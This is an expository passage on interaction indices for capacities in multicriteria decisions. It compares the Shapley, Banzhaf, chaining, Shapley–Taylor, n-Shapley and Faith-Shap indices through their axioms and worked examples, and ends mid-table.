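Supporters of the Shapley interaction index can argue that it involves no choice beyond the Shapley value. Anyone who already reports the importance of single criteria as Shapley values has decided how to average over groups. A pair of criteria that only work together is in effect one criterion, so its index should be that criterion's Shapley value. Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom extend this rule from such partnerships to every other group. Grabisch and Roubens accept that a different value would lead to a different interaction index, but on this argument anyone who objects to the index's weights must also object to the Shapley value.

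An analyst who reports Shapley values for single criteria and Shapley interaction indices for pairs usually wants the two to be consistent, and they are. In the four-criteria example, a criterion has a Shapley value of 0.2 if a given other criterion is always absent and 0.333 if that other criterion is always present, and the interaction index of the two equals the difference. If the analyst used some other average for pairs, this relation would generally fail unless the capacity was 2-additive, in which case all the averages agree.

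The argument depends heavily on efficiency, which here applies only to single criteria. Their values already add up to the full total, and the indices of larger groups come on top of it. In the four-criteria example, the four values add up to 1 and the six pairs add another 0.8. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes a rival index, treats this as a critical shortcoming. Efficiency is also harder to justify for a decision maker than for players who have earned money together. The players must divide all of the money and no more, so their shares have to add up to it, while an examiner has nothing to divide between statistics and algebra. Values that add up to 1 are easier to read as percentages, but that is a much weaker reason for preferring one average to another.

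## The Banzhaf interaction index, which gives every group equal weight

An examiner who has nothing to divide can do without efficiency, and Shapley's weights then lose much of their support. The simplest alternative is to count every context once. Marc Roubens proposed this in October 1996, at a meeting in Brussels of a European working group on multicriteria decisions. His index is the plain average of the marginal interactions:

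Iᴮ(S) = 1/2ⁿ⁻ˢ · Σ Δ_S μ(T), over all groups T that share no member with S, where s is the size of S.

For a single criterion this is the Banzhaf value, which is why it has the name Banzhaf interaction index.

In the four-criteria example, each pair has four contexts and a Banzhaf index of (0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = −0.05, so any two criteria are very mild substitutes by this measure. Their Shapley interaction index is +0.133, which indicates mild complements. The indices differ because the value −0.6 occurs in two of the four contexts but at only one of the three context sizes.

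With ten criteria, each of the 256 contexts gets 1/256 of the weight. Of these contexts, 182 have three, four or five members, so these sizes together get 71% of the weight, compared with a third in the Shapley index. The empty context gets 0.4% instead of 11%.

Drawing a context in this way amounts to tossing a coin for each of the other criteria. This explains the Möbius form of the index, which Roubens also found:

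Iᴮ(S) = Σ m(T) / 2^(t−s), over all groups T that contain S, where t is now the size of T.

As in the Shapley index, the fraction is the probability that the other t − s members of T are all in the context, which is 1/2^(t−s) when coin tosses choose the context. For a pair in the example, the sum is 0.6 − 1.2/2 − 1.2/2 + 2.2/4 = −0.05. The Shapley index divides by t − s + 1 instead of 2^(t−s). These divisors are equal when T has at most one more member than S, so the two indices of a pair can differ only if m is non-zero on some group of four or more criteria. In the school's 3-additive capacity, both indices are −0.45 for mathematics and physics and +0.10 for literature with either science.

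| Group size in the four-criteria example | Shapley interaction index | Banzhaf interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.133 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The full list of Banzhaf indices determines the capacity, as the Shapley list does, but the conversion back is easier. It replaces the Bernoulli numbers with weights of 1 for S itself, −1/2 for groups with one extra member, 1/4 for groups with two, and so on. For a pair, the weighted sum is −0.05 + ½ × 0.2 + ¼ × 2.2 = 0.6.

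### Merging two criteria into one

The Banzhaf value satisfies a condition called 2-efficiency in place of the Shapley value's efficiency condition. Suppose a school replaces two subjects with a single joint subject, in which a student is either good at both or at neither. Under 2-efficiency, the value of the joint subject must equal the sum of the two subjects' original values.

In the four-criteria example, the Banzhaf value of a merged pair is the plain average of what it adds to the four groups of remaining criteria, (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.55. This equals the sum of the two criteria's separate Banzhaf values, 0.275 + 0.275. The merged pair's Shapley value is 0.533, but the two separate Shapley values add up to 0.5.

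The gap can be much larger. If only the worst of four marks counts, each subject has a Shapley value of 1/4. Merging two of them leaves three indispensable subjects worth 1/3 each, so the pair's total drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the examiner's standards have not changed. The Banzhaf values are 1/8 each before the merger and 1/4 each after it, so the pair's total stays at 1/4.

Grabisch and Roubens give a short proof that 2-efficiency forces equal weights. Linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry already make the value of a criterion a weighted sum of what it adds to each group, with a weight p_t that depends only on the group's size t. For any group T that contains neither criterion 1 nor criterion 2, μ(T∪1) appears twice in the sum of their values. Its coefficient is p_t in the value of criterion 1, which joins T, and −p_(t+1) in the value of criterion 2, which joins T∪1.

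The merged criterion is either wholly present or wholly absent, so its value never involves μ(T∪1). For the two sides to be equal for every game, the coefficients of μ(T∪1) must cancel, so p_t = p_(t+1). This holds for every group size, so all groups have the same weight. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups without criterion 1, and the dummy axiom makes their weights add up to 1, so each gets 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With four criteria, Shapley's weights are 1/4 for joining the empty group and 1/12 for joining a single criterion, so they don't cancel.

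Ehud Lehrer had already proved a stronger theorem in 1988, which assumes only that the merged player is worth at least as much as the two separate ones. Grabisch and Roubens acknowledge this and present their own proof as simpler.

Unlike the Shapley values, the Banzhaf values are not efficient, because they do not always add up to 1. They add up to 1.1 in the four-criteria example, to 0.5 if only the worst of four marks counts, and to 1.5 for three voters who decide by majority. Dividing each value by the total fixes the sum, but the total varies between capacities, and the rescaled values are neither linear nor 2-efficient. If only the worst of four marks counts, each rescaled value is 1/4 before the merger and 1/3 after it, the same as the Shapley values.

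2-efficiency also applies only to the criteria that merge. In the same case, the Banzhaf values of the other two subjects rise from 1/8 to 1/4 each, although they were not merged. The Banzhaf value therefore makes importance only partly independent of how finely the list divides the subjects.

### The same condition for interactions

Grabisch and Roubens extend the condition from values to interactions. Generalised 2-efficiency requires that when two criteria are merged, the interaction of the merged criterion with any third criterion equals the sum of the two original criteria's interactions with that third criterion. The same must hold when a larger group replaces the third criterion.

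Suppose criteria 1 and 2 merge in the four-criteria example. The marginal interaction of the merged criterion with criterion 3 is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = 0 if criterion 4 is absent, and 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.2 if it is present. The average is −0.1, which is twice −0.05, as required. The Shapley interaction index of the merged criterion and criterion 3 is also −0.1, because there is only one context of each size. But before the merger, criteria 1 and 2 each had a Shapley index of +0.133 with criterion 3. So under the Shapley index, two criteria that each complement criterion 3 become a substitute for it when merged, which is hard to explain to a decision maker.

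The limit condition completes this second characterisation. It requires that if there are no criteria outside S, the index of S equals its marginal interaction in the empty context, which is then the only context. For two criteria on their own, the index must be μ(ij) − μ(i) − μ(j). This condition sets the scale, since without it one could double the index of every pair and still satisfy the other conditions. The Banzhaf interaction index is the only index that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry, generalised 2-efficiency and the limit condition. The proof repeats the cancelling argument, with marginal interactions in place of weights. It does not need the recursive axiom, so the complaint that this axiom is tailor-made does not apply.

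So far each criterion has been either present or absent. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value and interaction index for multichoice games*, adapt 2-efficiency to criteria with several levels, such as fail, pass and distinction. For example, with three subjects graded this way, the marginal interaction of the first two can be measured by comparing fail with distinction in each. The index for those two subjects is then the sum of half the marginal interaction when the third subject is a fail, all of it when the third is a pass, and half of it when the third is a distinction. The pass counts double because the index sums ordinary Banzhaf indices over steps between neighbouring grades, and a pass belongs to two steps, from fail to pass and from pass to distinction.

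### The pair's coefficient in the best quadratic fit

A different argument for equal weights comes from approximation. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) argues that because a capacity has exponentially many values, it is natural to replace it with a simpler function close to it.

A linear function gives each group a constant plus one number for each criterion in it. A quadratic function also adds one number for each pair in the group. The best fit minimizes the sum of squared differences from μ over all 2ⁿ groups. In the four-criteria example, the best fit gives the following weights.

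| Group size | Number of groups | Weight μ | Best linear fit | Best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.113 | −0.188 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.438 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.913 |

In the linear fit, every criterion adds 0.275, its Banzhaf value. In the quadratic fit, the first criterion adds 0.35, the second 0.30, the third 0.25 and the fourth 0.20. Each criterion already present changes the next one's contribution by −0.05, which is the Banzhaf interaction index of a pair. The actual contributions are 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.4, so the quadratic fit averages out much of the variation.

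The coefficient equals the index because the errors of the best-fitting quadratic function average zero in each of four classes of groups: those with both criteria, only the first, only the second, and neither. Changing the function's constant cannot improve the fit, so the errors average zero over all groups. Changing the coefficient of criterion 1 affects only the groups that contain it, so the errors average zero over those groups, and therefore also over the groups without it. The same is true for criterion 2. Changing the coefficient of the pair affects only the groups that contain both criteria, so the errors average zero there too. It follows that they also average zero in the other three classes.

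The fit and the capacity therefore have the same average weight in each class. In the example, these averages are 0.7 for groups with both criteria, 0.45 for groups with only the first, 0.45 for groups with only the second and 0.15 for groups with neither. The average marginal interaction is 0.7 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.15 = −0.05. In a quadratic function, a pair's marginal interaction equals its coefficient in every context, so the pair's coefficient in the fit must be −0.05.

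In 1992 Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, solved the linear and quadratic cases. They showed that the linear coefficients are the Banzhaf values and called this "a new justification" for using them to measure voting power. R. P. Coleman had already found the linear coefficients in 1961 for functions that describe electrical switching circuits, and Hammer and Holzman say that a 1965 observation about them is essentially equivalent to their own. They also derived the pair's coefficient, Σ m(T)/2^(t−2), four years before Roubens proposed the same expression as a measure of interaction. Grabisch and colleagues then solved the problem for polynomials of every degree and showed that the Banzhaf interaction index of a group of s criteria is the group's coefficient in the best fit of degree s.

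When absence is coded as 0 and presence as 1, a pair's coefficient can change with the degree of the fit. In the four-criteria example, it changes from −0.05 to +0.05 in the best cubic fit, which also has a coefficient for each triple. Coding absence as −½ and presence as +½ makes every coefficient a Banzhaf index whatever the degree, so raising the degree adds new terms without changing the existing ones.

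Hammer and Holzman point out that the best linear fit to a capacity never falls when a criterion joins a group, but the best quadratic fit can. In their example, a group is worth 1 if it contains three particular criteria and 0 otherwise. The quadratic fit falls from 0.125 for the empty group to −0.125 for a group with just one of the three. The fitted function is therefore not always a capacity, and it is safer to use it for summary numbers than as a model of anyone's preferences.

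The least-squares argument for the Banzhaf index also depends on what one approximates. A decision analyst usually cares about the scores of options and uses the group weights to compute them. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, fit the Choquet integral instead of the capacity, giving equal weight to all combinations of marks between 0 and 1. The pair's coefficient in the best 2-additive form (plus a constant) is then a third index. In the four-criteria example, this index gives 2/7 of the weight to the empty context, 3/7 to the contexts with one criterion and 2/7 to the context with two. The result is (2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4)/7, or about +0.029. Least squares alone therefore does not determine the sign of the interaction, but it supports the Banzhaf index for someone who wants to summarise the group weights.

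### Criteria with their own probabilities

Tossing a fair coin for each criterion is reasonable if nothing is known about which groups are likely to occur. In the second version of the translator example, French and German together add 0.2 for a candidate without experience and 0.6 for one with it, so their Banzhaf index is the average of the two, 0.4. But if 90% of the applicants have experience, an employer may care more about the weighted average, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56.

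*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, by the same two authors, develops this idea. Each criterion i is present with its own probability p_i, independently of the others, and the weighted Banzhaf interaction index is the expected marginal interaction in the resulting random context. In Möbius form it is

Σ m(T) × (the product of p_k over all members k of T outside S), over all groups T that contain S.

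This index equals the ordinary Banzhaf index when every probability is ½. It is also the coefficient of S in a least-squares fit of degree s that weights each group's squared error by that group's probability.

In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member counts as "present" when voting yes. The weighted index of members i and j is 1 − 2p_k, where p_k is the probability that the third member, k, votes yes. If k nearly always votes yes, one more vote is usually enough, so i and j are substitutes. If k nearly always votes no, both of their votes are usually needed, so they are complements. At p_k = ½ the two effects cancel and the Banzhaf index is zero.

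For criteria 1 and 2 in the four-criteria example, the index is 0.6 − 1.2p₃ − 1.2p₄ + 2.2p₃p₄.

| Probability of criterion 3 | Probability of criterion 4 | Weighted index of criteria 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.40 |

The probabilities could come from voting records, or from the share of past applicants who were good on each criterion. The index then depends on the population as well as the decision maker, so two employers with the same capacity but different applicants would get different interactions. It also treats all criteria alike only if the probabilities are equal. Independence is the harder condition to meet in practice, because a student who is good at statistics is more likely than others to be good at probability. If records show such a link, an analyst can still average the marginal interactions over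 the groups that actually occur, but the formula above no longer gives that average.

Averaging the weighted index over unknown probabilities also shows how the two main indices differ. If each criterion has its own unknown probability, and all combinations of values are equally likely, the average is the Banzhaf index. If all criteria share one unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average is the Shapley index.

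The second assumption might suit an examiner with a class of unknown ability, since a strong class is likely to do well in every subject and a weak class in none. Contexts with nearly all or nearly none of the other subjects are then more common than with coin tosses. In the four-criteria example, the two subjects are complements in those contexts, so the average rises from −0.05 to +0.133. The first assumption suits criteria that have little to do with one another, such as a candidate's languages and the distance from home to the office.

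### Where there is no total to share out

Ridaoui and colleagues make the most direct case for the Banzhaf index. They write that efficiency "simply does not make sense" in voting and in multicriteria decisions. In their view, a voter's power is the ability to turn a losing group into a winning one, and the natural measure is the number of groups where this happens, each counted once. They treat criteria as voters, so a criterion's importance is the same kind of count, and interactions should follow the same rule.

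The equal weights of the Banzhaf interaction index follow from a condition on mergers that makes sense whether or not there is anything to divide. This is a strong counterargument to the case for the Shapley interaction index, which relies on efficiency. The Banzhaf index also keeps the consistency between values and interactions. In the four-criteria example, a criterion has a Banzhaf value of 0.3 when a given other criterion is always absent and 0.25 when it is always present. Subtracting the first value from the second gives the pair's interaction index, −0.05.

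Ridaoui and colleagues hold that the Shapley index is the relevant one when an analyst uses the Choquet integral to turn a capacity into scores, and that the Banzhaf index is the relevant one when the analyst uses Owen's multilinear extension instead. The multilinear extension treats each mark between 0 and 1 as the probability that the criterion is present.

Under the previous section's assumptions about the other marks, the average joint effect of two criteria on the multilinear score is their Banzhaf index, not their Shapley index. In the four-criteria example, the multilinear score averages 0.15 if subjects 1 and 2 are both at 0, 0.45 if only one of them is at 1, and 0.7 if both are. Raising one subject from 0 to 1 adds 0.3, and then raising the other adds 0.25.

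In the example, the multilinear model oddly gives 0.4375 to a student with exactly half marks in all four subjects, while the Choquet integral gives 0.5. Most work on capacities in decision analysis uses the Choquet integral, and for its users the point about average effects favours the Shapley index. They can still prefer the Banzhaf index because of how it handles mergers, or because they want to summarise the weights of groups rather than the scores of options.

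## Indices whose terms must add up to the total

An analyst may want to present the values for single criteria and pairs as a breakdown of the total, with one part due to statistics, one to probability and one to the two in combination. The terms should then add up to the total, but Shapley values and Shapley interaction indices do not. In the four-criteria example, the values and pair indices add up to 1.8 instead of 1. Including the triples (−0.4) and the full set (2.2) raises the sum to 3.6. The Banzhaf values and pair indices add up to 0.8.

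Adding the pair interactions to the Shapley values counts each interaction twice. In the 2-additive version of the school's capacity, where literature with either science weighs 0.85, the three single weights (0.45, 0.45 and 0.3) add up to 1.2, and the three pair interactions (−0.4, +0.1 and +0.1) bring the sum down to the total of 1. The Shapley values (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) already add up to 1 because each includes half of that criterion's interactions, so adding the pair interactions again gives 0.8.

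For a 2-additive capacity, the terms therefore add up to the total if the list gives the single weights instead of the Shapley values. If larger groups matter, a list that stops at pairs leaves a remainder. In the four-criteria example, the Möbius transform m is 0 for single criteria and 0.6 for each of the six pairs, for a sum of 3.6. The triples and the full set together contribute −2.6, which brings the total to 1. A list of singles and pairs that adds up to 1 must distribute this −2.6 among its terms, and there is more than one reasonable way to do so.

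### The chaining index

Marichal and Roubens published the chaining index in 1999. It extends the Shapley value to larger groups in a different way from the Shapley interaction index, and efficiency still applies only to its values for single criteria. To calculate the index for a pair, we put all the criteria in random order without merging the pair into one item. The context is every other criterion that comes before the later member of the pair, or before the last member of a larger group.

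The Möbius form is very short:

Chaining index of S = Σ (s/t) · m(T), over all groups T that contain S.

The fraction s/t is the probability that the last member of T to arrive belongs to S, because all the other members of T are in the context only in that case. For a single criterion, the fraction is 1/t and the index is the Shapley value. For a pair in the four-criteria example, the index is 0.6 − ⅔ × 1.2 − ⅔ × 1.2 + ½ × 2.2 = +0.1.

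The later member of a pair tends to come late in the order, so larger contexts get more weight. In the example, the empty context gets a weight of 1/6, the two contexts with one criterion get 1/3 between them, and the context with both other criteria gets 1/2. This weighting makes little difference for pairs but a lot for triples. The Shapley interaction index of a triple is −0.1, the plain average of −1.2 without the fourth criterion and +1.0 with it. The chaining index gives the second value three times the weight of the first, so the result is +0.45.

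Fujimoto and colleagues characterise the chaining index by adding two conditions to those for cardinal-probabilistic indices. The first is efficiency for single criteria. The second, partnership allocation, requires the index of a partnership, such as French and German in the translator example, to be a fixed multiple of any one member's value. This multiple can depend only on the size of the partnership. They reason that the index and the value both measure what the complete partnership adds to other groups, so the ratio between them should be the same in every game.

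In the first version of that example, each language has a Shapley value of 0.2 and their Shapley interaction index is 0.4, so the ratio of index to value is 2. In the second version, where languages are worth more with experience, each has a Shapley value of 0.233 but their index is still 0.4, so the ratio falls to 1.71. The chaining index keeps the ratio at 2, so it gives 0.467.

The chaining index of a partnership is always the sum of its members' Shapley values. In the second version, experience has a Shapley value of 0.533, so the partnership's 0.467 is the two languages' combined share of the total of 1. This share is useful to know, but the index double counts by design. Listing the two languages alongside their interaction counts 0.467 twice. In the four-criteria example, the chaining values and pair indices add up to 1.6.

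### Correcting the single terms

Researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models introduced the stricter demand that single and pair terms together add up to the total. They treat the features of an input as players. The worth of a group is the model's prediction when each feature outside the group is replaced by a stand-in, such as its average value. The total is the prediction with all features minus the prediction with none. The result is a game but usually not a capacity, because adding a feature can lower the prediction.

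*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) studies a model that judges whether a film review is favourable. For a review promising that whodunit fans won't be disappointed, the interaction that captures the negation is 0.778 of the total change in the model's score. Such a fraction is hard to interpret unless all the terms add up to the total.

The simplest way to get such terms is to keep the Shapley interaction index for pairs and remove the double counting from the single terms:

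single term of i = φ_i − ½ Σ_j I_ij, over all other criteria j.

In the four-criteria example, this is 0.25 − ½ × 3 × 0.133 = 0.05. The four single terms add up to 0.2 and the six pairs to 0.8, for a total of 1. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) credits this correction for pairs to Lundberg and colleagues, extends it to groups of any size, and calls the results n-Shapley values. Here n is the order, which is the size of the largest groups in the list, not the number of criteria.

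Raising the order by one adds a term for each group of the new size, equal to that group's Shapley interaction index, and corrects the terms of all smaller groups. The correction for a smaller group is the sum of the new terms for groups that contain it, multiplied by the Bernoulli number B_k, where k is the number of extra members in each containing group, as in the earlier formula that recovers m from the Shapley interaction indices. The four-criteria example has the following n-Shapley values.

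| Order | Each single | Each pair | Each triple | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | | | |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.133 | | |
| 3 | 0 | 0.233 | −0.1 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 2.2 |

Every row adds up to 1 once each term is multiplied by the number of groups of its size. The first row is the shortest breakdown, the Shapley values, and the last is the complete one, the Möbius transform. The terms for the largest groups rest on the same axioms as the Shapley interaction index. The terms for smaller groups follow from the condition that the terms must add up to the total, since Bordt and von Luxburg show that the Bernoulli numbers are exactly the coefficients that satisfy it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) calls this sum condition an extended efficiency axiom.

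### Giving the remainder to the largest groups in the list

Dhamdhere and colleagues considered this correction for pairs and rejected it. Their example has three features that are each worth 1, plus a bonus c if all three are present. They would expect single terms of 1 and pair terms of c/3, since nothing distinguishes one pair from another. But the Shapley interaction index of each pair is c/2, so the pair terms add up to 3c/2, and the single terms must shrink to keep the total right. The paper gives the corrected single term as 1 − c/3, but its own formula leads to 1 − c/6. The objection still holds with the right value, because a bonus of 12 makes each corrected single term −1, although each feature adds at least 1 to every group it joins.

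Their alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, leaves the smaller groups alone. If k is the order, each group with fewer than k members gets its own m(S), and each group with exactly k members gets

Σ m(T) / C(t, k), over all groups T that contain S,

where C(t, k) is the number of groups of k criteria inside T. Each larger group's m is thus split equally among the groups of k inside it. For order 2 in the four-criteria example, the single terms are 0. A triple contains three pairs, so each gets a third of −1.2, and the full set contains six, so each gets a sixth of 2.2. The index of a pair is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.367 = +0.167.

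The same index comes from a random order in which the context is everything before the *first* member of S. An interaction m(T) then goes to S only if S consists of the last k members of T in that order. In any order, T has exactly one such set, so each m(T) is allocated once and the terms add up to the total.

Five axioms uniquely determine the Shapley–Taylor index. Four are linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and efficiency, which here covers all terms up to order k. The fifth, interaction distribution, concerns games in which a group has a positive worth if it contains a set T and zero worth otherwise. It requires the index to be zero for every proper subset of T with fewer than k members.

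The proof starts with a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. Suppose T has t members, with t at least k. The dummy axiom gives zero to any group with a member outside T, and interaction distribution gives zero to any group of fewer than k members inside it. Only the groups of exactly k members inside T remain, and by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1/C(t, k). If T has fewer than k members, the whole amount goes to T. Linearity extends the result to every game.

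The Shapley–Taylor index takes its name from a Taylor series. If every criterion joins a random group with the same probability x, the group's expected weight grows from 0 to the total as x goes from 0 to 1. The expansion of this expected weight around x = 0 starts with a term equal to the sum of the single weights, followed by a term for the pairs, and so on. The index cuts the series off before order k and assigns the remainder to the groups of size k. In the four-criteria example, the first-order term is 0, so the six pairs share a remainder of 1.

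Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the terms for the largest groups then mix interactions of different sizes, and point out that a higher order reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. More awkwardly, if a capacity gives no weight to single criteria and treats all four criteria alike, the six pairs must share the total of 1 equally, so each gets +1/6 whatever the pairs and triples weigh. Suppose an examiner passes any student who is good at two of four subjects. Two subjects are then substitutes if the student is good at exactly one of the other two, and have no interaction if the student is good at both. The Shapley–Taylor index for each pair is still +1/6, while the Shapley interaction index is 0 and the Banzhaf interaction index is −1/4.

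### The best fit that preserves the total

*Faith-Shap* makes a similar criticism. In one example, 11 people work on a task. In any group of two or more, each person contributes 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so all 11 together produce 5.5. A person working alone produces nothing. The Shapley–Taylor terms for single people are therefore 0, and the 55 pairs share the 5.5, so each pair gets +0.1. People who cooperate poorly thus appear as complements. If each pair loses 0.2 instead, all 11 together produce 0 and every Shapley–Taylor term is 0, although groups of two to ten still produce something.

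The example's only irregularity does occur at the group size from which the Shapley–Taylor index takes its single terms. But the same problem arises with the four-subject examiner, and a task that nobody can start alone is plausible.

The Faith-Shap index chooses single and pair terms by least squares, so that the terms inside each group add up to something as close as possible to the group's weight. The equal-weight fit in the previous section does the same and gives the Banzhaf interaction index for pairs. Faith-Shap differs in two ways. The fit must be exact for the empty group and for the whole set, which guarantees that the terms add up to the total. Every other group has a weight proportional to

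(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where s is the size of the group.

With four criteria, a group of one or three has twice the weight of a group of two. If the list contains only terms for single criteria, these weights give the Shapley values.

Linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency don't determine an index on their own, because the n-Shapley values and the Shapley–Taylor index both satisfy them. *Faith-Shap* proves that only one index satisfies all four and is also a best fit for some choice of weights. For pairs, when the list stops there, it is again an average of marginal interactions:

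Faith-Shap index of i and j = 6 Σ (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! · Δij μ(T), over all contexts T.

In the four-criteria example, the empty context gets 0.3 of the weight, the two contexts with one criterion share 0.4, and the context with two criteria gets 0.3. The index for each pair is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.06. Each single term is 0.16, so the four single terms contribute 0.64 to the total and the six pairs contribute 0.36.

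The equal-weight fit gave −0.05 for the same pair. Most of the change comes from requiring the terms to add up to the total. If the fit must be exact for the empty group and the whole set but weights all other groups equally, the coefficient of each pair is already +0.029. This requirement alone therefore turns the criteria from mild substitutes into mild complements.

For the 11 people, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 that describe all groups of two or more. For the examiner who wants any two subjects out of four, it gives −0.1 to each pair. These terms are better descriptions than the Shapley–Taylor terms, but they fit the smallest groups poorly, since a person alone achieves 0 and Faith-Shap gives 0.95.

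The next table shows the sum of the terms inside a group of each size in the four-criteria example. The row for uncorrected Shapley terms uses Shapley values and Shapley interaction indices without adjustment.

| | One criterion | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weight | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Uncorrected Shapley terms | 0.25 | 0.633 | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| n-Shapley values, order 2 | 0.05 | 0.233 | 0.55 | 1 |
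| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 1 |

None of the breakdowns comes close to the weight of 0.6 for two criteria. Terms for single criteria and pairs alone can't reproduce a weight that rises, stays level and then rises again as criteria are added.

### Where the larger interactions go

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that for models without interactions above the chosen order, the n-Shapley values, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap all give the same terms, provided that the worth of a group is computed with suitable stand-ins for the missing features. For a 2-additive capacity, the terms are the single weights and m(ij), as in the adjusted school. The indices differ only in how they treat larger groups. If a group of three or four has m = 1, the indices of order 2 divide that 1 as follows.

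| | Each pair in a group of three | Each single in a group of three | Each pair in a group of four | Each single in a group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |

The school's original capacity has m = −0.1 for its three subjects together. The Shapley–Taylor index leaves the single terms at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.3 and subtracts 0.033 from each pair's term. The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap both subtract 0.05 from each pair's term and add 0.017 to each single term. These two indices are also identical in Dhamdhere and colleagues' example with a bonus for three features, so the negative single terms they found objectionable can occur with Faith-Shap too.

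Whatever the division, adding half of each pair term to the single terms of its two members gives the ordinary Shapley values. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) verifies this for all three indices. In the four-criteria example, each criterion belongs to three pairs and so gets back 1.5 times the pair term, and 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.133, 0 + 1.5 × 0.167 and 0.16 + 1.5 × 0.06 all equal 0.25. Accepting Shapley values for single criteria is therefore no reason to prefer one of these breakdowns over another.

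The remainder can be large in practice. Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, calculated the worth of every group of words for six language models on 24 twelve-word sentences. Interactions among three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance. A breakdown into single words and pairs has to include all of these interactions in its terms for single words and pairs.

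The choice of index also affects which contexts get the most weight for a pair. In the previous section, the Shapley interaction index was the average when criteria share one unknown probability of being present, with all values equally likely. The Shapley–Taylor index of order 2 gives more weight to low probabilities, the chaining index to high ones, and Faith-Shap to those near one half. The Shapley–Taylor and chaining weights are mirror images, and for any pair the Shapley interaction index is midway between the other two indices. In the example, the Shapley–Taylor index is 0.167, the chaining index is 0.1 and the Shapley interaction index is 0.133.

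### An average is not a share

A defender of the older indices can reject the requirement that the terms add up to the total. A Shapley value is the average weight that a criterion adds, while an interaction index is the average change that one criterion makes to the weight another adds. These are different kinds of quantity, like a car's average speed and its average acceleration, which do not add up to the length of the journey. Marichal and Roubens describe interaction in this way, as the average of what j adds when i is present minus the average of what j adds when i is absent. Fujimoto and colleagues describe efficiency as an axiom "dedicated to values".

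On this view, the mistake in the four-criteria example is to add the numbers that give 1.8, just as it would be a mistake to add a speed to an acceleration. The same reply applies to a complaint by Dhamdhere and colleagues about majority voting. In a committee of three, the Shapley interaction index of any two members is 0, which they find unexpected because no member can decide anything alone. But 0 is the correct average over the two cases in the previous section, in which the third member votes no or votes yes. The Shapley–Taylor index is +1/3 because it gives the "no" case twice the weight of the "yes" case.

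Requiring the terms to add up to the total also has a drawback, which mostly affects the terms for smaller groups. At order 2, the pair terms of all three breakdowns are still averages of marginal interactions, but the single terms no longer measure importance. Each criterion in the example adds 0.25 on average, but its single term is 0, 0.05 or 0.16, depending on the breakdown. At order 3, the pair terms may not be averages either. The n-Shapley term of a pair then gives a weight of −1/6 to the context with both other criteria, so the more strongly the pair complement each other in that context, the lower their term.

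The terms also depend on the maximum order the analyst chooses. In the example, the n-Shapley term of a pair rises from 0.133 to 0.233 and then to 0.6 as the order goes from 2 to 4, although the examiner's preferences stay the same. *Faith-Shap* treats this dependence as an advantage, since the values in a breakdown have to suit the set of terms it includes. That is reasonable for a breakdown, but it is a serious defect in an index meant to describe how two criteria depend on each other.

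Which side is right depends on whether someone wants a total explained. A bank that tells an applicant why a model lowered her credit score by 40 points should give reasons that add up to 40. An examiner's capacity has no such total, since the weight of 1 for the whole set is only a convention. Even researchers who explain models still use the older Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, although neither gives terms that add up to the prediction. These indices are the main targets in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), for example.

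## The objection that an average hides interaction

An interaction index that averages over contexts can be zero because large values of opposite sign cancel. Suppose an examiner gives any one of three subjects a weight of 0.2, any two a weight of 0.8 and all three a weight of 1. The marginal interaction of any two subjects is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = +0.4 without the third and 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.4 with it. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both weight these two contexts equally, so both are 0.

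These subjects are not independent. The Choquet integral is 0.2 × the worst mark + 0.6 × the middle mark + 0.2 × the best mark. It gives the following scores to two students with the same mark in subject 3.

| Mark in subject 3 | Student with 10 and 10 in subjects 1 and 2 | Student with 2 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
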